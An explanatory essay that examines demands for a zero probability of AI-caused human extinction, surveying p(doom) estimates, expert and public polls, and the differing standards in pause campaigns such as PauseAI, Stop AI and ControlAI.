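# Calls for zero acceptable probability of AI-caused human extinction

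## What a demand for zero extinction risk says

Some campaigners and writers hold that any chance of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI), however small, is unacceptable. An obvious objection is that nothing is free of risk. Every car journey and every power station carries some chance of killing someone, so a society that permitted only risk-free activities would permit none. How far the demand can be defended depends on whether its proponents can answer this objection.

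The demand stems from fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at practically every mental task. Experts worry about two broad routes to disaster, in which people either turn a very powerful system into a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The argument became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, then wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

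### The terms

Much of the quarrel over "zero" comes from people who use the same word for different things. Seven terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of all humans | An engineered virus leaves no survivors |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a loss of comparable size that humanity can never reverse, such as permanent disempowerment or collapse | People live on, but machines make every important decision from then on |
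| p(doom) | A person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, often with no fixed definition or time span | "Mine is about 20%" |
| Acceptable probability | The highest chance of an outcome at which someone would still permit the activity that causes it | An authority licenses a dam only if the yearly chance of a breach is below one in 10,000 |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after every safeguard | A car with belts, airbags and good brakes can still kill its driver |
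| Background risk | The chance of extinction from all causes if the activity in question does not take place | An asteroid kills everyone in a world that never built advanced AI |
| Added risk | The difference an activity makes to the total chance of extinction, which may be negative | A system that deflects asteroids lowers the total |

Zero tolerance is the position that the acceptable probability is zero, so that any real chance of the outcome rules the activity out.

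P(doom) is the loosest of these terms. Axios notes that some people who quote one mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Humanity could lose control and survive, so neither statement is an estimate of extinction, although people repeat both as if they were.

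### How likely, and how likely is too likely

An estimate of the probability of extinction describes what somebody expects to happen. It can't settle how much probability anyone should accept, which is a decision about what to permit.

The forecasts cannot be based on counts of past cases, because human extinction has never happened and could happen only once. An insurer who gives a driver a 2% chance of an accident this year, by contrast, has counted accidents among similar drivers. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, meaning he expects extinction at least as strongly as he would expect to draw the one black ball from a bag of ten. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has offered 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (both remarks are in Axios). More recently he called 10% within a decade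 "not an unreasonable estimate" while adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. In the group's *FAQ* on her methods, she gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers refute that claim. Second, every policy, including carrying on as before, already relies on somebody's guess. Grace does not think the forecasts are very reliable, and would rather see them prompt closer analysis than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

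Her latest survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. It asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites figures that put the 25th percentile at 1%. The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the team drew its names.

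In the previous round, in 2023, the median answer to the same general question was 5%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Individual answers varied very widely around these medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

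Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the 2023 question itself encourages alarm. Grace can partly answer this, because researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The figure therefore does not come from a core of worried enthusiasts. But this is a weaker answer to the complaint about wording, since a leading question would influence casual respondents too.

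Estimates can still depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and none answered below 5%. The organizers had invited people who already took the danger seriously, so the result is weak evidence of what experts at large think. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment much more likely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a higher median answer, between 40% and 60%, among the audience at a public event at Harvard before it began. That audience had chosen to come, and the organizers had added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded to the question.

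Individual estimates also differ in their time periods and assumptions, which are not always stated. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming that governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Readers can't tell from those numbers alone which man is more pessimistic. Large harms short of extinction need a separate estimate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, where "catastrophe" meant something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses.

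Agreement on a number also doesn't make it a measurement. Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and their answers clustered around 10%, much more tightly than the researchers' answers. He thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls.

Most of this spread doesn't matter to someone who holds zero tolerance, because 5% and 25% lead to the same verdict so long as the risk is real and above zero. Grace's methods page discusses the worry that respondents unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something more like 0.01%, or even a millionth of one per cent. If that worry were right, it would badly damage the claim that the present danger is outrageously high, but it wouldn't affect a strict demand for zero. The researchers who answered 0% would threaten that demand, and so would the wording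 of the surveys, because a person can give 10% to "extinction or disempowerment" and assign all of it to disempowerment.

The same surveys show that researchers' estimates of the risk do not settle whether they find it acceptable. In the December 2024 round, AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make researchers most optimistic over the next five years: 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, Portfolio reports. Combined with the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, this means that roughly one researcher in seven or more saw that much danger and still preferred the current pace or a faster one (assuming that the people who received each question were alike). Some of them may think that speed makes AI safer, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

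People who disagree widely about the odds of extinction can also agree on what to do. A reader who commented on Hanania's article thought that a 2% chance and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, aimed at reducing the chance by a few orders of magnitude. Pollsters have asked separate questions about how much risk members of the public would accept.

### Three readings of "zero"

A person who says that the only acceptable chance of extinction is zero may mean one of three things.

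On the rhetorical reading, "zero" is an emphatic way of saying that the present risk is far too high. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, made a similar point without using the word when he put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

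On the moral reading, "zero" expresses the principle that nobody may knowingly impose any chance of extinction on everyone. Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" suggests this reading, since it would still partly apply if the odds were better.

On the regulatory reading, "zero" is a standard that an authority must apply before it permits development. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, came close to calling for such a standard in March. He told Canada's House of Commons that it is "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that "could evade human control", according to International Business Times Australia.

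None of these three people explicitly asked for zero risk, and it would be unfair to attribute the full demand to any of them. But their remarks help show what a speaker would count as success. If engineers cut the risk from 10% to one in a billion, someone who used "zero" rhetorically could be satisfied, but someone who meant it as a moral principle could not, because some risk would remain and the people exposed to it never agreed to it. A regulator would want to know who had established the one-in-a-billion figure, and how.

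The force of the objection that nothing is free of risk depends on how the demand is read. If the demand is rhetorical, the objection barely applies, because the demand was never for a literal zero. If it is a moral principle, the objection applies directly. If it is a regulatory standard, the objection becomes the practical complaint that no applicant could ever pass.

### Zero of what?

Someone who means zero literally still has to say which risk should be zero, and the choice can reverse the verdict on advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction over the coming century is 2% without advanced AI. With it, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, but AI also helps prevent pandemics and other disasters, which lowers the risk from everything else to 0.5%. The total risk therefore falls from 2% to about 1.5%.

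If "zero" refers to total risk, the world fails the test with or without AI, and no decision about AI could meet the demand. If it refers to added risk, this AI passes, because the total fell by half a percentage point. If it refers to extinction caused by AI, the same AI fails, because a 1% chance of that remains. The demand is usually worded as no extinction from AI, which most naturally fits the third meaning. A proponent who switches to added risk has a much better answer to the objection that everything is risky, but concedes that a dangerous technology could be acceptable if it removed enough danger elsewhere.

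A standard that limits the risk added by each model can also miss the total risk. Suppose five companies are each about to release an equally capable system, and there is a 10% chance that systems of this kind kill everyone. Each company can argue that its own model adds almost no risk, because the other four would go ahead without it. All five would pass a test of zero added risk per model, but the 10% chance of extinction would remain. To avoid this, the standard has to either cover all developers together or be based on what each model could do, regardless of what the others release.

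Time raises a similar problem for risks that are small but not zero. A risk of 0.04% a year appears as 0.0% in a table with one decimal place, but over a century it comes to nearly 4%. A yearly risk of exactly zero stays zero over any period, so the period matters only once a very small ceiling replaces exact zero. One in a million per year, per model and per century are three different rules, and the strictest for a single model may be the loosest for an industry that releases hundreds.

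## What pause and stop campaigns have demanded

Campaigners against advanced AI seldom specify which risk must be zero, or over what period. Most ask for a halt until AI is safe, without defining how safe it must be. Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, comes closest to demanding zero risk. It wants a permanent ban because, it argues, nobody can prove that AI will stay safe forever. But neither Stop AI nor the larger campaigns say outright in their main texts that the probability of extinction must be zero.

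### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the first demand to reach a wide public. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and many people who work in AI, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The companies were to spend the time on shared safety rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase comes from criminal law, where it sets a very demanding standard under which juries still sometimes convict innocent people, so the signatories were asking for strong evidence rather than certainty.

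Other parts of the letter are more absolute. The signatories asked several rhetorical questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilisation?" (quoted in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*). Answering no rules out any chance of losing control, however small. Freethink complained that none of the scenarios in the questions sets out a specific path to extinction, which leaves readers with "a generic sense of alarm". The complaint seems fair, since the signatories also asked about propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control. It would also be hard to set a limit on the probability of an event that nobody has described.

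Two months later, hundreds of business leaders and academics signed a second text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The text, a single sentence from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

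Mitigating a risk means reducing it. Governments work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war without expecting to bring the chance of either to zero, so comparing AI to them suggests that the sentence was not a call for zero risk. The sentence also didn't commit anyone to stopping anything, which may be why the heads of companies that build advanced AI were able to sign it.

### PauseAI

According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, and it has grown into a network of local groups. PauseAI's demands are stricter than the open letters', but it words them differently from one passage to the next.

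In the headline of its proposal, in the version dated October 9, PauseAI (2024) asks governments to halt the training of models stronger than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can subject them to democratic control. Developers have long since trained stronger models. Later in the proposal, the group asks for a treaty under which governments would permit the training of such models only "if their safety can be guaranteed". In its FAQ, the group calls for a ban on more powerful general systems "until we know how to build provably safe AI".

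These three phrases set different standards. Aircraft manufacturers know how to build planes safely, even though a few planes crash. A guarantee sounds stronger, but people guarantee products that sometimes fail. A mathematical proof, if one is possible for an AI system, would leave no risk in whatever it covered. PauseAI doesn't define any of the phrases, so its supporters could want anything from an airline's safety record to complete certainty.

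Other passages suggest that PauseAI would accept less than certainty. The group does not want to ban existing systems, because "we don't think current AI models are an existential threat", and it considers it likely that most of the next ones won't be either, which falls short of the certainty a zero-risk standard would require. Yet the pause could be permanent. The proposal allows that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), and PauseAI holds that governments should then never permit the training.

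PauseAI wants any superintelligence to be both safe and under strong democratic control. The group considers even a controllable superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country, so a zero probability of extinction would meet only the first condition.

### Stop AI

In a press release for a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, Stop AI (2025) argued that because extinction is permanent, developers carry "the burden of proof regarding absolute safety". It claimed that no experiment can show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, a question PauseAI leaves open. It concluded that nobody should ever build such a system and that governments should ban it permanently.

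Stop AI's demand for "absolute safety" that lasts "forever" amounts to zero tolerance for risk, although the group does not state it as a probability. In an undated proposal, Stop AI argued that hopes of curing cancer or fixing climate change cannot justify building such a system without "proof that it will stay safe forever".

Extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety than for a new car. But it does not follow that the evidence has to be perfect, and the press release contains no other argument for requiring absolute safety.

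It is also unclear whether any evidence could satisfy Stop AI. The group wants a new US federal agency to oversee AI and says that, "most importantly", the agency's members must believe that controlling a smarter-than-human system is impossible. An official who became convinced that such a system was safe would no longer qualify. The demand for proof therefore amounts to a ban, which Stop AI openly says it wants.

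Stop AI's proposal also calls on governments to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4. For systems based on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all modern AI, it would cap the whole of training at 10<sup>12</sup> arithmetic operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. (Stop AI compares this limit with the power of IBM's Watson computer, but its figure for Watson is a speed, not a total.) A cap that low would remove far more than chatbots. Stop AI, the strictest of the campaigns, gives some weight to the harm this would cause. It first says that systems above the cap should be phased out slowly to prevent the collapse of infrastructure, but in the same sentence it decides that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction" and that quick action is preferable.

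Stop AI's case for a ban does not rest on zero tolerance alone. The group also objects to advanced AI because of mass unemployment, surveillance and faked images, among other things, and it would ban AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video. It would probably still want its ban if extinction were proved impossible. It also argues from the size of the risk. The press release attributes an estimate of a 19% chance of extinction to 2,778 AI researchers, although the survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment. A demand for absolute safety does not require that figure, but the group evidently expects it to persuade people.

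### ControlAI and the Statement on Superintelligence

ControlAI works mainly through legislators. Its *Our Campaign*, an early version of its appeal, warned that a successful attempt to build superintelligence "would risk our extinction as a species" and counted 24 British members of parliament and officials as supporters. By 2026 the count had passed 125 lawmakers in the UK and 30 in Canada. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now calls on countries to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence, and states that no method exists to contain or control it.

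ControlAI names no level of risk at which the prohibition should end. This could mean that it tolerates no risk at all, or that it opposes development now, while nobody knows how to control such a system. People who endorse the campaign tend toward the second view. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes that "Control must come first". In an endorsement that ControlAI displays, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it "completely unacceptable" to proceed without "any concrete plan to control it", a much lower bar than proof of absolute safety.

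The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Russell similarly said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a proposal to require "adequate safety measures", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*.

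Russell is right that the signatories describe how the prohibition could end, though most people would probably call a prohibition with no end date a ban. Neither of the signatories' conditions requires zero risk. Scientists broadly agree that some vaccines are safe, even though they know these vaccines harm a very small number of patients. They could likewise agree that an AI system with a known residual risk is safe, and voters could then accept or reject the system. The signatories leave scientists to decide how small the risk would have to be.

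### The statements of 2026

In July 2026 several leading figures in the AI industry signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they wrote that industry, government and society may need the option of buying time to deal with new risks and build safeguards. They asked for an option to slow down but did not specify when anyone should use it.

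Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He explained his decision in seven posts on X, the first of which drew more than 110 million views within a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

"Gambling with our lives" became the famous phrase, but his proposals were fairly modest. He was optimistic about coordination because he thought recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made American labs more likely to agree to slow down. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he added that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

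A few lines in the thread come closer to a standard of acceptable risk. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which prints the thread in Turkish, includes Coxon's view that an attempt to rush alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. Because this standard compares courses of action, it would permit a dangerous one if every alternative were worse, which a strict zero would not. Coxon also asked researchers whether they would want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and he objected to private companies making such a large decision. Insider.gr reports that he judged that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a slowdown by all companies, which suggests that a company could do so responsibly with either.

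Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year and did not work in safety research, so his own authority is limited. The reactions of more senior people gave the thread much of its weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published a day earlier, Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) compares Coxon's and Amodei's statements and concludes that they agree only on the diagnosis. That seems right, and it shows how people who are equally alarmed by a risk can differ over whether to take it.

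Politicians and officials went further than Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In the same week, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place around the safety and security of AI, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. Türk's phrase sounds as absolute as anything in PauseAI's proposal, but he applied it to AI safety in general and may not have meant it literally.

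### How strict the demands are

The table sorts the texts by the strictest standard in each. "Until safe" means that a text makes safety the condition for going ahead but does not require a guarantee or proof of it.

| Date | Who made the demand | Operative words | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Until safe |
| May 2023 | Signatories of the Center for AI Safety statement | "Mitigating the risk" | None stated |
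| October 2024 | PauseAI, proposal | "if their safety can be guaranteed" | Proof of safety |
| Undated | PauseAI, answers to questions | "provably safe AI" | Proof of safety |
| July 2025 | Stop AI | "absolute safety" | Proof of safety, which here amounts to zero |
| October 2025 | Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Until safe |
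| 2026 | ControlAI | "by anyone, anywhere" | None stated |
| July 2026 | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | The option of buying time | None stated |
| September 2026 | Coxon | "a temporary ban" | None stated |
| September 2026 | Türk | "cast-iron guarantees" | Proof of safety, if meant literally |
| September 2026 | Sanders | A pause and a ban on superintelligence | None stated |

No demand in the table explicitly sets the acceptable probability of extinction at zero, and only Stop AI's is equivalent to doing so. Demands for zero therefore appear to be rare among organized campaigns. The table is weaker evidence of what individual campaigners believe or say, since a speech or social media post can be much blunter than a document written for governments.

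None of the texts sets a very low limit on risk either, like one in a million. That would let a campaign condemn the present danger without having to explain why other risky activities, like driving, are acceptable. Campaigns may avoid naming a number because it would lead to arguments about how to measure the risk and whether a company that claimed to be under the limit should get a license. People who would disagree about the number can also unite behind "until it is safe."

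### Airplanes, revolvers and gamblers

The comparisons campaigners use best fit the rhetorical reading, in which "zero" is used for emphasis. PauseAI asks readers whether they would board a test flight on a plane whose engineers think it has a 14% chance of crashing, and adds that "right now, we're all boarding the AI plane."

The 14% is the mean answer from a survey of AI researchers. PauseAI also gives the median, which is 5%, so half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or less, and a minority with very high estimates pull the mean up. The survey's question also covered disempowerment, so not every outcome that the plane comparison treats as a crash would kill everyone. Even so, no authority would keep an airport open with either crash rate. An airport with 500 departures a day would lose 70 planes daily at 14% and 25 at 5%.

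PauseAI's plane comparison is a good argument that a risk of this size is far above anything people accept in ordinary transport. It doesn't support a literal zero, because the people who would refuse this plane board other planes, which also crash occasionally. At a risk of one in a billion per flight, the same airport could expect one crash in about 5,500 years, and hardly anyone would refuse to fly from it.

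Axios tells a version of the airplane analogy in which Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. If the engineers have no method for making the plane safe, passengers have reason to distrust a low estimate of the risk as well as a high one. This is an argument for waiting until a method exists, as most of the campaigns ask.

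PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks well-known people by their estimates and places ordinary dangers among them. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, has a one in six chance of killing the player, or about 17%. Ten pulls, with a spin of the cylinder before each, kill with a probability of 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 84%. Amodei is listed just above the single pull. Further down are a year of weekly BASE jumps (parachute jumps from buildings and cliffs) and, at the bottom, the yearly risk of a shark attack. The list therefore includes a risk that most people accept, since they swim in the sea despite sharks.

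Unlike a flight, Russian roulette offers the player nothing worth having. Many people would refuse a revolver with a billion chambers for that reason alone. Their refusal would not show that they consider a one-in-a-billion chance of death too high, since they accept a greater one whenever they drive to the shops. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases might find surgery a better comparison, since a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly agree to an operation with a 14% chance of killing him.

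The charge of gambling does not depend on a number in the same way. PauseAI ends its list by saying that "However high your p(doom) is", you probably agree that AI companies should not be allowed to gamble with our future. The list includes Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. If even he is supposed to agree, the complaint must be partly that the companies are staking something that does not belong to them, not only that the odds are bad. Coxon's phrase and Stop AI's charge that OpenAI is "knowingly risking everyone's lives" contain the same idea.

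Here the rhetorical reading overlaps with the moral one, but the word "gamble" still gets much of its force from the size of the risk. A bus driver also risks other people's lives without asking each of them, and nobody calls that gambling, because the chance of an accident on any one trip is tiny.

### The quarrel over absolute claims

Absolute language can make it harder for a movement to win allies. In October 2024, a Stop AI organizer explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* why the group planned a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, and argued that the long-term risk of extinction exceeds 99%. One commenter respected the protest but strongly wished that Stop AI would not tie itself to that figure. The commenter wrote that even the group's natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they broadly agreed with it but did not believe extinction was certain.

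In the discussion that followed, the organizer conceded to critics that the group's press release was hasty and needed more nuance. The organizer also corrected its presentation of the mean of one survey and the median of another as a single range. But the organizer stood by the main point, arguing that a conclusion can sound extreme and still follow from its premises, and that people who can find no fault in the reasoning ought to accept it. The press release was also meant for worried members of the public whom the group wanted to move to action, rather than for specialists.

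This doesn't really answer the objection about PauseAI's supporters, which was that potential allies do not believe the claim. They would still not believe it now, even if it later turned out to be true. Stop AI could also have dropped the figure and lost little, because its demand for proof of absolute safety would be just as strict if the risk were 1%.

A supporter of the sit-in made a better tactical case, arguing that disruptive groups need to attract a few committed people rather than win majority approval, and that an uncompromising message selects for such people. On this view, moderates win the concessions, but extremists shift which positions count as moderate. If that is correct, Stop AI's talk of absolute safety could help PauseAI by making a conditional pause look reasonable. Other participants thought such protests only make the cause look unserious to people in the technology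 industry. Neither side offered much evidence about AI campaigns specifically.

Campaigners also have a reason to be careful with certainty, because someone who is sure that everyone is about to die can find it easier to justify extreme measures. Stop AI's slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All", according to Techdirt, and the group has always described itself as nonviolent. It later announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, Transformer reports. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies. One man's alleged conduct does not show that the slogans were to blame.

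A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* objects to the goal of zero risk itself. The commenter thinks that people in AI safety talk too much about "totally quashing risks rather than reducing them", and that this leads them into unproductive reasoning. The commenter would rather ask which AI policy most reduces total existential risk, including risks unrelated to AI. Someone who rates the danger from AI as low and other dangers as high might then leave AI development alone, while someone who rates the danger from AI as high could support the pause PauseAI wants without claiming that the risk can or must be zero.

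## What surveys show about how much risk people would accept

No published survey appears to have directly asked the public, AI researchers or campaigners for the highest chance of AI-caused extinction they would accept, so nobody can say what share of each group would answer zero. The nearest evidence comes from questions about trade-offs, pauses and proof of safety. Polls show plenty of public support for a pause, which campaigners often cite, but people can support a pause without refusing every risk.

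### Trade-offs and limits

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

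Anyone who refuses every chance of catastrophe must also refuse a 1% chance, so if people answered consistently, the first result means that at most about half of this sample has zero tolerance for catastrophe. The true share may be much lower, because someone who refuses a 1% chance might accept one in a thousand or one in a million. This limit doesn't apply to extinction, since some people who would risk a catastrophe for such large benefits might still refuse to risk extinction.

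The support for delay says less about zero. A person can welcome a cut from 5% to 0.5% without finding the remaining 0.5% acceptable.

Noetel's main finding is that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. He calculates from expert forecasts that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, equivalent to five large airliners crashing every day. That is an average of 600,000 deaths a year. The forecasters think a disaster is unlikely in any given year, but that one would kill far more people than the average.

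Like PauseAI's plane comparison, a demand for aviation's level of safety allows some risk. If AI could kill people only by causing extinction, an extinction risk of about one in 50 million per year would result in the same average of 150 deaths a year in a world of eight billion people.

The two results are also hard to reconcile. If 94% wanted aviation's level of safety and only half refused the 1% gamble, at least 44% wanted that level of safety but did not refuse the gamble, even though a 1% chance of catastrophe is vastly worse than anything in aviation. This may be because the gamble came with enormous benefits. Some respondents may also have pictured chatbots in one question and something much more powerful in the other. Either way, a single answer from such a survey is a poor guide to the limit a person would settle on after some thought.

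Specialists have not given a number either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements about thresholds, meaning predefined points above which developers must do more to reduce a risk. The statements cover who should set a threshold, how to justify it and what should happen when a company crosses it, but not what probability is acceptable. The experts generally agreed that a threshold needs a justification, but they did not agree on what would count as one. The candidates included people's preferences, cost-benefit analysis and limits borrowed from other industries.

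If experts can't agree on how to justify a limit on acceptable risk, members of the public who have to name one in a few seconds may choose zero because it is the only number that seems to need no justification. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get a limit from an opinion poll.

### Pauses, bans and proof of safety

Most polls ask about policies rather than how much risk people would accept. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 US adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

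The 64% combines two groups who may want different things. People who say "until it is proven safe" would accept development under that condition, though "proven" is as vague here as in PauseAI's demands. People who say "never" might refuse any risk of extinction, or they might not want superhuman machines even if they were harmless.

PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists similar results. In one British poll, 83% said governments should require AI companies to prove their models are safe before releasing them. In a US poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 69.1% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 62.9% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. PauseAI has an obvious interest in collecting favorable polls, though other organizations ran these.

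The last two figures differ by only about six percentage points, which is surprisingly little. A six-month pause would sacrifice relatively little, while a ban could mean giving up whatever benefits such systems might bring. Many respondents are probably expressing a general worry about AI rather than weighing each policy on its merits.

Support also shifts with the wording. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. It estimated that 51% of the population supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. A slightly earlier YouGov poll had found 58% to 61% support, and Elsey and Moss's more neutral wording may explain part of the difference. They also warned about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when a pollster asks about something they have never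 considered.

YouGov changed its method later that year. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked only those who had not called this impossible how concerned they were. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and stopped asking beforehand about a pause, a question that might have turned people against AI before they reached the main one.

Agreement depends even more on the audience than on the wording. Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In one 2023 poll, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites 70% agreement among 1,001 US voters in July 2023 and about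 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the event in its title, a talk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of respondents agreed beforehand and 96% afterward.

Most people who disagreed with the sentence did not say they would accept a chance of extinction. Many told Rethink Priorities that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Rejecting that idea is a judgment about likelihood, and someone who makes it could still hold that any real chance of extinction would be intolerable.

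The Harvard survey also shows how quickly such views can change. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. In about an hour, their median estimate of the risk rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Soares is a coauthor of the study, and people who have just heard him speak may feel pressure to agree with him. Still, if estimates of the risk can change that much in an evening, answers about how much risk is acceptable could probably change too.

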